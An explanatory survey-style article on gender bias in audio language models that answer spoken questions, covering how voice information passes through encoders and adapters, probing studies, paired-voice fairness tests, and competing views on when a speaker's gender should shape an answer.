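# Gender bias in spoken question answering: whether audio models use a speaker's voice appropriately

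## How audio models answer spoken questions

Spoken question answering means answering a question that someone asks aloud. Traditional systems work from a transcript. An audio model is a language model that takes the recorded speech itself as input. Researchers also call it a SpeechLLM, SpeechLM or large audio-language model. A recording contains the speaker's voice as well as the words, so an audio model can give a man and a woman different answers to the same question.

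A speaker's voice should sometimes affect a model's answer. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (Choi, Seol and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the question "What are my sex chromosomes?", whose answer depends on who is asking, with a request for a good restaurant, where answering women and men differently would risk reinforcing a stereotype. Much of the research on gender bias in audio models examines how to tell such cases apart and whether current models respond to them differently.

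People now ask voice assistants about symptoms, jobs and purchases, and a user who gets a skewed answer can't see the answer that someone with a different voice would have received. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) list healthcare, recruitment and personal assistance among the settings where speech technology is already used. They also explain why the problem is harder in speech than in text. An editor can delete "she" from a sentence, but the sound of a voice is part of every word, and attempts to remove it tend to damage the rest of the signal.

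### Pipelines and audio models

The older design is a pipeline, or cascade. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), lists its modules: a detector that marks when someone is speaking, a speech recogniser that writes a transcript, a language model that answers in text, and a synthesiser that reads the answer aloud. Only the transcript reaches the language model, so if a man and a woman ask the same question and the recogniser transcribes both correctly, the language model receives identical input.

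So a pipeline can produce stereotyped answers, but it has little opportunity to vary them according to the speaker's voice. A speaker may still reveal gender in words ("as a mother of two"), and the recogniser may make more mistakes for one group than for another. Lin and colleagues mention that telephone codecs, the software that compresses calls, degrade women's speech more than men's.

An audio model skips the transcript. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a neat way to express what this could add. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer, and let I stand for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The "acoustic surplus" of a task is then

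I(A; Y) − I(T; Y).

The surplus is close to zero for a trivia question, because the words contain everything that matters. It is positive for the question about chromosomes, because the voice contains some information about the answer that the transcript lacks. A positive surplus means only that the voice would help predict the answer. Whether a model should use the voice is a separate ethical question.

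Access to sound does not guarantee that it affects an audio model's answers. Billa compared audio models with pipelines that contained the same underlying language model. On sorting news stories by topic, the audio model Ultravox agreed with its matching pipeline almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is full agreement), and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio, an Alibaba model that many bias studies use, diverged more from its pipeline, with agreement between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that need only a transcript. Audio models can therefore differ considerably in how closely they resemble a pipeline.

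### One question, stage by stage

Most audio models consist of a speech encoder, an adapter and a backbone. A user might take two seconds to ask, "What are my sex chromosomes?"

Software first converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The spectrogram retains the speaker's pitch and timbre. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent large audio model whose spectrogram has 128 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, so a two-second question becomes about 200 columns.

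The speech encoder turns these columns into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process. Many models use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which produces 50 vectors a second, or 100 for this question. Qwen3.5-Omni uses its own encoder, which produces one vector every 160 milliseconds, or about a dozen for the same question.

Whisper's encoder retains information about the speaker's gender, even though developers train Whisper to transcribe and a transcript is the same whoever speaks. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, on 2,000 labelled clips. On 500 new clips, it identified the speaker's gender from the encoder's vectors with 94.6% accuracy. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports similar success for three different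 encoders, with scores of 0.92 to 0.94 where chance is 0.5. However, the backbone gets only the information that the encoder passes on. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) proposes removing the main encoder blocks, partly to preserve acoustic cues of this kind.

The adapter then converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the backbone can use and usually shortens the sequence. The model in *TS-OPD* (2026) is typical. It has a Whisper encoder, an adapter that shortens the encoder's output fourfold (the 100 vectors become 25), and a text model with about four billion parameters. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes the adapter's output as "more text-like", which raises the concern that the adapter may remove information about the speaker's voice.

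In some systems, the adapter removes much of the information about the speaker's gender. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) tested how well a probe could detect gender before and after the adapter in two translation systems. The probe's score fell from about 90 to 61 out of 100 in ZeroSwot and from 68 to 54 in SeamlessM4T. Guessing would score roughly 50. They also examined translations of phrases such as "I was born", which French renders with *né* for a man and *née* for a woman. With hardly any gender information left, SeamlessM4T usually chose the masculine, so it was right for 90% of the words that referred to men and 14% of those that referred to women.

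These were translation systems, though, and adapters differ between models. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) found in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* that a probe could recover speaker gender without error from the middle of Qwen2-Audio's encoder onward, and that the adapter preserved all of this information. Some models replace continuous vectors with discrete tokens drawn from a fixed set. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that this kind of compression can discard acoustic cues.

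The backbone is the text language model on which developers build the rest of the system. It receives the adapter's vectors together with any typed text, such as instructions or answer options, and generates a reply. Information from the audio can reach the backbone and still have little effect on the reply. Banerjee and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio recordings alongside typed text that contradicted them, for example a claim that the speaker was male when the voice was female. They estimated that the text contributed about 18 times as much to the output as the audio did. That ratio comes from direct conflicts and may not hold when the text doesn't mention gender, as in most everyday questions. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) also found that gender information was present but unused in audio models, and attributes this to training that does not reward attention to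 sound.

### What makes a voice sound male or female

The vocal folds in the larynx open and close many times a second, and listeners hear the rate as pitch. The vocal tract, the throat and mouth above the folds, strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The strengthened bands, called formants, give a voice much of its timbre, and a longer tract lowers their frequencies.

Male puberty enlarges the vocal folds and the vocal tract. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* gives average pitches of about 120 hertz for men and 200 for women, and average vocal tract lengths of 18 and 15 centimetres. Pitch and formants together account for nearly all of the difference that listeners perceive between male and female voices. He, Tang and Xian (2026) recorded 40 men and 40 women for *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*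 and also found substantial differences in both pitch and formants. In the experiments of *Gender identity is indexed and perceived in speech*, the movement of pitch within a word also affected how masculine a speaker sounded.

The strongest cue to a speaker's gender depends on the voice. The review *Voice gender diversity* finds that pitch is the strongest predictor overall and that results for formants are mixed. But formants mattered most in a study of synthetic voices of ambiguous gender. Listeners also relied on one formant in particular when they heard whispered speech, which has no pitch.

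The figures for pitch and tract length are averages, and individuals vary so widely that some women have lower voices than some men. Before the age of about 12, according to *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children*, the pitch of boys and girls overlaps so much that formants are almost the only difference. Speakers can also deliberately change their pitch, but can alter the length of their vocal tract only slightly. Even so, people judge a speaker's sex quickly and usually correctly. *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal Vocalizations* cites evidence that listeners can identify it from less than two cycles of the vocal folds, about a hundredth of a second for a typical woman's voice.

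Perceived gender is the gender that a person or a classifier assigns to a voice. Sex is a matter of bodily characteristics such as chromosomes and anatomy, and gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither. The three often coincide, but a transgender man who takes testosterone may have a deep voice and XX chromosomes. A model that relied on his voice would answer a question about his chromosomes incorrectly. It would do better if he asked whether a formal letter should call him "Mr", because forms of address follow gender identity. A voice is direct evidence only of perceived gender, and classifiers make errors even about that.

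Studies differ in whether they record a speaker's sex, the speaker's gender identity, or the gender that the voice conveys to listeners. Fucci and colleagues labelled speakers by the pronouns they had declared. Choi and colleagues used synthetic voices, which have no sex or gender identity, and checked with two classifiers that each voice sounded clearly male or female.

### Bias from the words and bias from the voice

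Content-triggered bias is stereotyped output caused by the words of a prompt, regardless of who speaks them. For example, if a user says, "My friend is a nurse. What should I buy for a birthday present?", the model might suggest a handbag because it associates nurses with women. Text models also have this bias. It can be measured with text benchmarks such as BBQ, a set of questions about people from stereotyped groups.

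Voice-triggered bias is an unjustified change in a model's output when only the speaker's voice changes. In one example from *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked DeSTA, an open audio model, to play a sales associate in a luxury shop and profile a customer from a short recording. DeSTA described a busy professional whether the voice was male or female, and the words were the same. But it said the man was perhaps a "high-stakes trader" and directed him to the watches, while it said the woman was possibly "a working mom" and directed her to accessories or shoes.

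*VIBE* states the standard of fairness as an equality. Where gender has no bearing on the request,

P(answer | words, male voice) = P(answer | words, female voice).

The condition about relevance is necessary because a correct answer to the chromosome question would usually break the equality. The equality also doesn't rule out bias triggered by what the speaker says. A model that steers every caller who asks about careers towards engineering treats all voices alike, but it may still be repeating a stereotype about who the typical caller is.

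### The paired-voice test

To isolate the effect of the voice, researchers play models the same words in male and female voices and compare the answers. They remove wording that reveals the speaker's gender, keep the instructions fixed, and usually switch off the random sampling that can make a model give different answers to the same recording. Choi and colleagues assembled 1,151 questions, 449 of them selected from an earlier dataset of spoken stereotype questions, and produced each in four male and four female voices, for a total of 9,208 recordings.

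A study needs several voices of each gender, because with one man and one woman, a difference in the answers could come from an accent, a speaking rate or a quirk of either voice. *VIBE* used recordings of 91 actors. It reshuffled the gender labels among the actors 10,000 times and counted how often a random division produced a gap as large as the real one. Each actor's clips stayed together in the reshuffling, because some eighty clips from one person are not independent evidence. This check would be much weaker with eight voices, which divide into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so even the most extreme result would turn up by chance about 3% of the time.

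Synthetic voices let researchers control how questions are spoken. One program can read thousands of questions in the same eight voices, with the same pacing and no background noise. But synthetic speech is less realistic, with less natural intonation, and Billa cautions that a probe trained on it may pick up artefacts of the synthesiser. The voices may also be unusually easy to classify. Both of Choi and colleagues' classifiers were right more than 99% of the time, but this is little evidence of how well they would classify callers whose voices are more ambiguous.

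Recordings of people have the variety that synthetic speech lacks, but few existing collections have many speakers asking the same useful question. *VIBE* uses recordings of actors reciting twelve neutral sentences in six emotions and gives the model its actual task, such as recommending hobbies, in a separate prompt. The voices are real, but the test differs somewhat from a user asking a question aloud.

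Researchers must also decide how the model may answer. Multiple-choice answers are easy to count and suit material from text benchmarks such as StereoSet, which pairs stereotyped options with their opposites. But this format forces a choice that real users don't ask for, and the letter a model chooses may not reflect all the information it holds. In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built small audio models and tested them on emotions, music and everyday sounds. On one set of musical notes, the models' choice of letter was up to 83 percentage points less accurate than a probe of their internal vectors. Retraining only the few weights that produce the letters recovered 30 to 42 points on average across six tasks. The tasks did not include gender, but the finding probably applies there too. A model that gives men and women the same letter may still hold information about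 their voices that would affect a longer reply.

When Banerjee and colleagues blocked part of the route by which typed claims influence Qwen2-Audio's output, the share of free answers that followed the text when it conflicted with the voice fell from 100% to 38%. They found no such effect in multiple choice.

Open-ended answers are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice answers, and they can reveal stereotypes that researchers didn't think to list as options. However, researchers then have to turn thousands of paragraphs into data. *VIBE* used a second language model to extract attributes, such as occupation or suggested hobby, from each reply. A human annotator checked 2,280 of these extractions and agreed with 97.2%, which suggests the extraction was reliable, though this rests on one person's judgement.

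## Three views of what a model should do with a speaker's gender

Supporters of the equal-answer view think a model should give the same answer to the same words, whoever speaks them. Supporters of the context view agree for most questions, but they want the model to use the speaker's voice to choose an answer for the few questions where the correct answer differs for men and women. Supporters of the ask-first view think a model should not decide a speaker's gender from their voice. They want the model to ask, or to give the answer for each case, when gender or sex matters to the answer.

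### Equal answers

Suppose a man and a woman give the same interview answer, word for word, and an audio model rates the man as more competent. The words can't explain the difference, and a man's voice is not evidence of competence. *VIBE*, by Lin and colleagues, includes a task of this kind, in which the model plays a senior HR manager who assesses a candidate and recommends a level of pay.

Supporters of equal answers can accept that men and women differ on average, but they argue that an average is a poor guide to the person asking. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful stereotyping as the use of group associations to draw "unwarranted inferences about individual members". *Gender is personal* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) gives the example of a pizzeria in Norway where an advertising screen guessed whether patrons were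 male or female and showed salad to women and meat to men. The guessing came to light only because the software crashed and displayed its code. Even if more men than women order meat, a woman who wanted it saw the wrong advertisement and had no way of knowing why.

Lin and colleagues call their standard "distributional invariance", and apply it only where gender is irrelevant, as in storytelling or general advice. They take an attribute of the model's replies, such as the hobby it suggests, and compare how often each value v occurs for male and female voices. With two groups, their score reduces to

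100 × ½ Σ |P(v | male voice) − P(v | female voice)|,

where the sum runs over all values of v. The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 100 when they have no value in common. If a model suggests a steakhouse to 60% of male voices and 40% of female voices, and a salad bar to everyone else, it scores 20.

This condition applies to groups, so a model could meet it even if voice affected many individual answers, as long as the effects cancelled out. In their survey of speech technologies, Lin and colleagues also set out a stricter condition, counterfactual fairness, under which the answer a speaker gets should stay the same if only that speaker's gender were different. Nobody can test this directly, because no current method changes the gender of a recorded voice without changing anything else. Researchers can use voice-conversion software instead, but it leaves artefacts in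 the recording that may affect the model's answers.

### Answers that depend on context

Choi and colleagues argue that earlier research on speech models went too far in treating every gender difference in the answers as a bias to eliminate. In some cases, they argue, giving everyone an identical answer may be inaccurate or inappropriate. For example, a model that gives everyone the same direct answer to "What are my sex chromosomes?" will be wrong for about half of the people who ask. Their other examples include forms of address and the rules of international sport.

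They were criticizing two papers from 2024. The criticism applies less to *VIBE*, which leaves such questions out. Both approaches depend on someone first deciding where gender matters. Choi and colleagues make that decision explicit by sorting their questions into three categories.

The context view also has a formal statement. Let a(m) be the correct answer for a man and a(f) the correct answer for a woman. For a gender-dependent question, the ideal is

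P(a(m) | words, male voice) = P(a(f) | words, female voice) = 1,

and for every other question the two distributions should be equal, as in *VIBE*.

To compare the answers that men and women receive, Choi and colleagues count how many male voices and how many female voices lead the model to each option k. They then calculate an overlap,

J = Σ min(N(m,k), N(f,k)) / Σ max(N(m,k), N(f,k)),

where N(m,k) is the count for male voices, N(f,k) is the count for female voices, and the sums run over the options. J is 1 if both groups get the same answers in the same numbers, and 0 if they have no answer in common. Suppose a model tells four men that they have XY chromosomes, tells three women that they have XX, and tells a fourth woman that she has XY. The minimum counts are 1 for XY and 0 for XX, and the maximum counts are 4 and 3, so J is 1/7, or about 0.14.

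On the context view, J should be close to 1 for a restaurant recommendation and close to 0 for the chromosome question. But a low J doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a model that told every man "XX" and every woman "XY" would also score 0.

Researchers who want models to use the voice disagree about how often. Ambilduke and colleagues report that ParaS2S, a benchmark of how well models respond to speaker traits, gives higher scores to replies tailored to gender even when nobody has asked for this. A model could therefore score well on ParaS2S for behaviour that another benchmark would penalise as stereotyping. Ambilduke and colleagues would let gender shape an answer only when the user explicitly requests it. They test gender personalisation with health questions that depend on sex, and with product recommendations where the options differ only in a label, such as "Men's"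 or "Women's" on a razor. They kept the tests this narrow because they found broader gender personalisation hard to separate from stereotyping.

### A model that ignores the voice

A language model given a perfect transcript responds only to the words, so it gets the best possible score, 0, on *VIBE*'s measure.

The same model can't do better than chance on the chromosome question. Assume for simplicity that every man who asks has XY chromosomes and every woman XX, and that equal numbers of each ask. If the model answers "XY" with probability p, it is right for a proportion p of the men and 1 − p of the women. Its overall accuracy is

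½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever the value of p, and a better backbone wouldn't change that.

Lin and colleagues warn in *VIBE* that a low score may come from a nearly constant answer, as in their hiring task, where most models default to middling competence and average pay. A fair employer presumably wants a model to ignore the candidate's voice. But a model that gives almost everyone the same assessment may also be ignoring what the candidates said, and the score alone doesn't show whether it is.

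### Asking first

The ask-first view comes from critics of automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to people from their face, body or voice. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) apply this criticism to speech in *Beyond the binary*. They argue that nobody can accurately determine gender from a voice and that "the only way to know somebody's gender is to ask them". Testosterone has deepened the voices of most cisgender men (men whose gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth), some trans women, many trans men and many non-binary people. Software that labels all of these voices "male" is therefore assigning a gender rather than recognising one.

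Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on gender or sex from Interspeech, a major speech conference, and found that about 74% never defined gender and 80% did not distinguish it from sex. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, had found similar habits in 58 papers on facial recognition. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of those papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. A researcher who takes gender to be a fixed physical trait will make the same mistake with voices as with faces.

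The case also rests on how misgendering affects people. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people. None could think of a way gender recognition would benefit its users. Seven thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than by a person, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven pointed out that you can correct a person. Two participants said that strangers usually got their gender right face to face but had got it wrong on the phone or in voice chat.

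The participants were responding to scenarios and had not used such software, so the interviews are better evidence of the harms they feared than of how often those harms occur. Hamidi and colleagues recommend that designers leave gender out where it is unnecessary, but they do not insist on eliminating gender recognition. Where gender is necessary, they recommend that designers tell users how the system might gender them, let them decline, and let them define and later change their own gender. One participant proposed that a system should "just ask" for pronouns, while another preferred that it use the person's name instead.

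This view can be combined with equal answers. In their survey, Lin and colleagues (Lin also led *VIBE*) call gender recognition from voice an "intrinsically unfair" task. They argue that greater accuracy would not remove the problem, because the software labels many people without their consent.

In formal terms, an ask-first model gives a reply such as "if you are male, a(m); if you are female, a(f)", or asks which applies. The reply doesn't depend on the voice, so

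P(reply | words, male voice) = P(reply | words, female voice)

holds for every question, including the gender-dependent ones that *VIBE* leaves out. This creates an awkward problem for measurement. On the chromosome question, a model that carefully explains both cases has an overlap J of 1, and so does a model that tells everyone "XY". To distinguish them, someone has to look at what the answers contain.

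The disagreement affects how researchers interpret their results. Choi and colleagues added the option "Cannot be determined" to one version of their experiment. The models generally chose it most often on gender-dependent questions. Choi and colleagues counted this against the models, but on the ask-first view that answer was the best one available.

The ask-first view is harder to apply to translation. Translating "I was born" into French requires choosing between *né* and *née*, and stopping a live conversation to ask about every such phrase would be impractical, although the software could ask once at the start. The alternative is to rely on the voice, but *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) warns that this could lead to worse translations for transgender speakers and people with vocal impairments.

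Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, want speech systems to infer a speaker's gender from the voice, not from who usually talks about the topic. A model that did this would stop calling a man "she" just because he was talking about nurseries, but it would still misgender a woman with a deep voice.

### Three questions compared

The three views give the following verdicts on a restaurant recommendation, a new neighbour and the chromosome question.

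| Question | Equal answers | Context | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please recommend a good restaurant" | Same recommendations for every voice | Same recommendations for every voice | Same recommendations, with no reason to ask about gender |
| How to welcome a new neighbour | Same suggestions for every voice | Same suggestions for every voice, with no overall lean towards one gender's stereotype | Same suggestions, perhaps after asking about the user's interests |
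| "What are my sex chromosomes?" | Outside *VIBE*'s scope; if applied anyway, one answer for everyone | "XY" for a male voice, "XX" for a female voice | An explanation of each case, or a question to the user |

All three views lead to the same conclusion about the restaurant example. The speaker doesn't mention details such as budget, location or diet, and asking about any of them would help more than a guess about gender.

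They also agree that the voice shouldn't decide how to welcome a neighbour, but they would score the answers differently. In Choi and colleagues' version, the speaker mentions that someone has moved in next door, and the model chooses between a continuation about a barbecue and one about home decor, recipes and a gardening project. A model that always chose the barbecue would pass a test of equal answers. Choi and colleagues would object, because they also measure whether a model's choices lean towards the male or the female stereotype across all voices. Supporters of the ask-first view might object to the options, since plenty of women like barbecues and plenty of men garden. The wording is also odd for a test of advice, because both continuations are things the speaker might say next, so the model is guessing what the speaker is like more than helping them.

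The three views differ most on the chromosome question. A strict equal-answer rule would allow a model to explain both cases but not to give men and women different direct answers. Under the context view, the model should answer "XY" to a male voice, which will be right for most of the men who ask and wrong for a trans man whose voice has deepened. Ambilduke and colleagues' narrower rule is harder to apply. The user is asking about their own body but hasn't asked the model to judge their sex from their voice, so the rule seems to favour a general answer. Ambilduke and colleagues also stress that their health questions are a diagnostic test and that they do not endorse inferring sex or gender for medical advice.

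Asking users their gender would not tell a model which chromosomes they have, because that depends on sex. Even asking what sex they were assigned at birth would not settle it for everyone, since some intersex people have chromosomes that fit neither usual pattern. The best reply is probably to give the usual pattern for each sex and add that only a genetic test can confirm an individual case. This reply is one sentence longer than "XY" and requires no guess. Asking works well for a form of address, because users know whether they want to be called "Mr" or "Ms".

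### Disputes about the facts

Experiments will not settle the moral part of this disagreement. But the strength of each position also depends on how current models behave, and researchers disagree about that too.

Equal answers are weak evidence of fairness if a model can't detect a speaker's gender. Ambilduke and colleagues therefore check whether models can classify speakers by gender before interpreting the answers. A model that detects gender and disregards it may be doing what supporters of equal answers want, while one that can't detect it may start to stereotype once a developer improves its audio processing.

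Choi and colleagues suspect that the Whisper encoder causes the bias, while Ambilduke and colleagues trace much of the stereotyping to the backbone. If the backbone is responsible, removing gender from the audio would do little to reduce the bias.

Researchers also dispute the tests themselves. Liu and colleagues point out that many models that reply in speech use a single fixed voice. A test of whether that voice drifts towards a stereotype will therefore find nothing, however biased the model is. *VIBE* raises doubts about whether multiple-choice questions capture the bias that users would meet in ordinary replies.

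The context view also assumes that a model can use gender for one question and ignore it for the next. Among the models Ambilduke and colleagues tested, those that were better at tailoring answers to gender on request also tended to stereotype more. If developers can't get the tailoring without the stereotyping, the case for equal answers or for asking the speaker becomes much stronger.

Finally, the context view works only if the voice is a reliable guide to whatever the answer depends on. Choi and colleagues concede that inferring gender from speech is probabilistic and may misrepresent people with gender-neutral voices. How much this matters depends on how often the guess is wrong and how much harm a wrong guess does. Better classifiers could reduce the errors, but the objection that the speaker never agreed to the guess would remain.

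## Whether audio models notice who is speaking

An audio model may notice a speaker's gender in three senses, which researchers test differently. Its internal vectors may carry gender information that a probe can detect. It may name the speaker's gender when asked. It may also use the speaker's gender in an answer when nobody has mentioned gender.

Women and men need different amounts of iron each day. If a woman asks a model how much she needs, it might give her the figure for men, even if it would correctly answer "female" when asked what gender she sounded like. A good result for one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a model that does poorly at using gender unprompted may still be able to recognize it from a voice.

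### Telling two speakers apart

In 2024, audio models seemed good at following conversations. Part of the evidence was Gaokao, a benchmark made from the English listening test in China's college entrance exam. Each recording is a conversation between a man and a woman, followed by a three-option question, such as what the woman likes to eat. In *Just ASR + LLM?*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2024) suspected that models could work out many answers from the words alone.

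The 919 questions that mention "the man" or "the woman" fall into two kinds. An identity-critical question depends on who said what. If the man says he loves fish and the woman says she would rather have beef, a model has to identify which speaker is the woman to answer a question about what she wants. A context-based question can be answered without identifying the speakers, because only one of them says anything relevant or both say the same thing.

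Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by swapping the gender in each one, adding the option "None of the above", and asking GPT-4 to answer from a transcript that labelled the speakers' genders. They classed a question as identity-critical if GPT-4 changed its answer to the other speaker's preference or action. By this test, 146 questions were identity-critical, and the other 773 (84%) did not require knowing who was speaking.

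The audio model WavLLM answered 73.2% of the context-based questions correctly and 58.2% of the identity-critical ones. Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, scored 62.2% and 43.2%. On identity-critical questions, a model that followed the conversation but ignored the voices would have to guess between the two speakers' answers and would be right about half the time, so neither model's score on them is impressive.

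Llama 3, a text model, did better than both with only an unlabelled transcript. It scored 64.3% on the identity-critical questions, probably because names and titles sometimes reveal a speaker's gender. Marking where the speaker changed raised this to only 66.4%, but adding each speaker's gender raised it to 91.8%. The questions were therefore easy enough for a model given each speaker's gender.

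WavLLM did benefit from the audio. When Wu and colleagues gave it a transcript instead, its score on identity-critical questions fell by 8.2 points, or about 12 questions. But its score also fell by 6.6 points on context-based questions, where the voices shouldn't matter, so most of the benefit may not have come from telling the speakers apart.

Their second test, "What Do You Like?", removes hints such as names. In 1,000 synthetic conversations, a man and a woman each mention a favourite food, drink or city, and the question asks for one speaker's favourite. When both favourites were among the options, every model without gender labels performed at chance. Accuracy rose when the other speaker's favourite was not an option. When the options were the other speaker's favourite, something nobody had mentioned and "None of the above", WavLLM almost always chose the other speaker's favourite.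 A text model reading a transcript without speaker labels could be expected to make the same mistakes, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the audio models were behaving like text models.

This is evidence that two early models failed to use gender even when the question required it. It doesn't show whether their vectors contained gender information, or whether they could have named the gender of a single speaker.

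Newer models have improved unevenly. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of "What Do You Like?" in which one of the two speakers asks the question, so the model has to recognise the voice. Qwen3-Omni scored 61.3% on this version, where chance is 50%. The researchers then trained it on altered conversations in which a cloned voice of a different speaker says one of the lines. This changes the correct answer but not the words, so a model can't do well without using the voices. The trained model scored 97.7%, and 98% on a smaller set of human recordings.

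Commercial models were also poor at this until recently. *M3-SLU* (2025) reported that GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reliably identify who said what. On another test, Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched a quotation to the right one of five voices 94.1% of the time, against 26.1% for Qwen3-Omni. But Gemini seems to rely partly on content. It scored 96.2% on questions about which lines came from the same person, but 47.6% when it also had to answer correctly after a line was moved to another voice. These tests measure whether a model can tell people apart, which may or may not involve gender.

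### Gender information inside the models

In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for gender information inside two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. "Paralinguistic" refers to what speech conveys besides words, such as the speaker's age, gender and emotion.

The backbone of each model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer revises the vectors it receives and passes them on. Yang and colleagues played the models recordings of male and female voices. For each layer, they averaged the vectors it produced for the audio into one vector per recording, then trained a linear probe to predict the speaker's gender from that vector. A linear probe can only multiply the numbers in the vector by fixed weights and add them up, so if it succeeds, information about gender must be present in a fairly simple form.

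The probe was accurate on layers 0 to 6. Its accuracy dropped at layer 7 and kept falling until it was close to chance, and it fell faster in Kimi-Audio than in Qwen2.5-Omni. A probe for the meaning of spoken commands showed almost the opposite pattern. Its accuracy was low up to layer 6, rose sharply at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. Yang and colleagues infer that layers 7 to 14 extract the user's intent and suppress information about the speaker in the process. They attribute this to training that focuses on content.

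An experiment on age supports this explanation. When a question began with either "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old", the vectors for the two versions became increasingly different between layers 7 and 14. When a child and an adult asked the same question without stating their age, the vectors became more alike over those layers. The models treated age as relevant only when the user stated it.

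However, a model may still carry gender information even when a probe performs near chance. Yang and colleagues also trained parts of each model to adapt answers to the speaker, and scored the results from −1 (always adapted to the wrong gender) to 1 (always adapted to the right one). Training only layers 20 to 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni raised its score from 0.100 to 0.590. The earlier layers didn't change, so they must still have been passing on gender information that the probe could barely detect. The same training didn't help Kimi-Audio, which scored −0.045, so that model may really have lost the information.

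The result also depends on where in the model researchers look. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that ended "The speaker's gender is" and examined the vector at the last word, where the answer is about to appear. They converted this vector into word probabilities after each layer, as if that layer were the last, and checked whether the correct gender was the more probable one. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it was most often the more probable one in the middle-to-late layers. These models are older than the ones in the probing study, but the two findings are compatible, because information about gender may fade from the vectors for the audio and still reach the vector at the last word when the model is asked for it.

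Not every model loses information about a speaker's gender in its later layers. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate speech encoder, so its backbone does nearly all of the audio processing. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, found that a probe for gender scored 0.998 out of 1 at both layer 8 and the final layer, 48. Accuracy at identifying the individual speaker, however, fell from 99.7% at layer 6 to chance by the final layer.

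The number of recordings used for probing could explain some of the contrast with Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Rahul and colleagues had 4,620 recordings, while the earlier study drew 100 for each gender. A probe with so few examples can easily miss a weak signal. This line of research concerns only the first ability, carrying gender information, and most of the models tested have it at least in their early layers.

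### Naming the gender when asked

Software built only to identify a speaker's perceived gender can do so very accurately. *MERaLiON-GR* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) describes one such recogniser, which consists of a speech encoder and a small classifier. In the team's tests, it was more accurate than their general audio model, MERaLiON-2, on all 15 sets of recordings, which covered eight languages.

The size of the gap varied widely between datasets. On FLEURS, a collection of people reading sentences aloud, the recogniser identified the speaker's gender correctly in 100% of the English recordings, while MERaLiON-2 did so in 49.61%, no better than chance. But on IEMOCAP, a set of English dialogues between actors, MERaLiON-2 scored 97.21% and the recogniser 98.90%. MERaLiON-2 can evidently name a speaker's gender in some conditions, so a single accuracy figure would be misleading.

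The MERaLiON Team then gave the audio model the recogniser's prediction along with the recording and asked, "what is the speaker's gender?" Its accuracy rose from 49.61% to 97.31% on English FLEURS, and from 36.08% to 96.08% on a set of Vietnamese recordings. These gains are less impressive than they sound because the model had been given a written answer. On one Thai set it still reached only 72.90%, although 97.86% of the predictions it received were correct. The experiment tested only whether the model could name the speaker's gender. It doesn't show that the model would use the label to give better advice, or that its own vectors lacked gender information before.

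Supplying a gender label can also mislead a model if the label is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio identified the speaker's gender correctly in 98.7% of recordings when it had only the audio. When a written description contradicted the voice, the model followed the description about 95% of the time, even though the prompt warned that the two might not match. If a recogniser misgendered a caller, a model like this one would probably accept the wrong label.

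Some models also score badly for reasons unrelated to what they can detect. In the *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025), Kimi-Audio gave the speaker's correct gender for 94% of 50 Chinese podcast clips, compared with 40% for Qwen-Omni and 18% for GPT-4o Audio. Guessing would get about half right, so 18% suggests that GPT-4o Audio was mostly declining to answer. In *SAKURA*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) left GPT-4o Audio out of their gender tests because it refused such questions. They attribute the refusals to restrictions that OpenAI added in training. On the ask-first view, refusing may be good behaviour.

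### From naming gender to using it

*SAKURA* tests whether a model that can name a speaker's gender can also reason from it. For each of 500 English recordings, the benchmark has one question that asks for the speaker's gender and another that requires a further reasoning step from the gender. Random guessing would score 50% on either. Qwen2-Audio scored 88.0% on the first question and 47.2% on the second.

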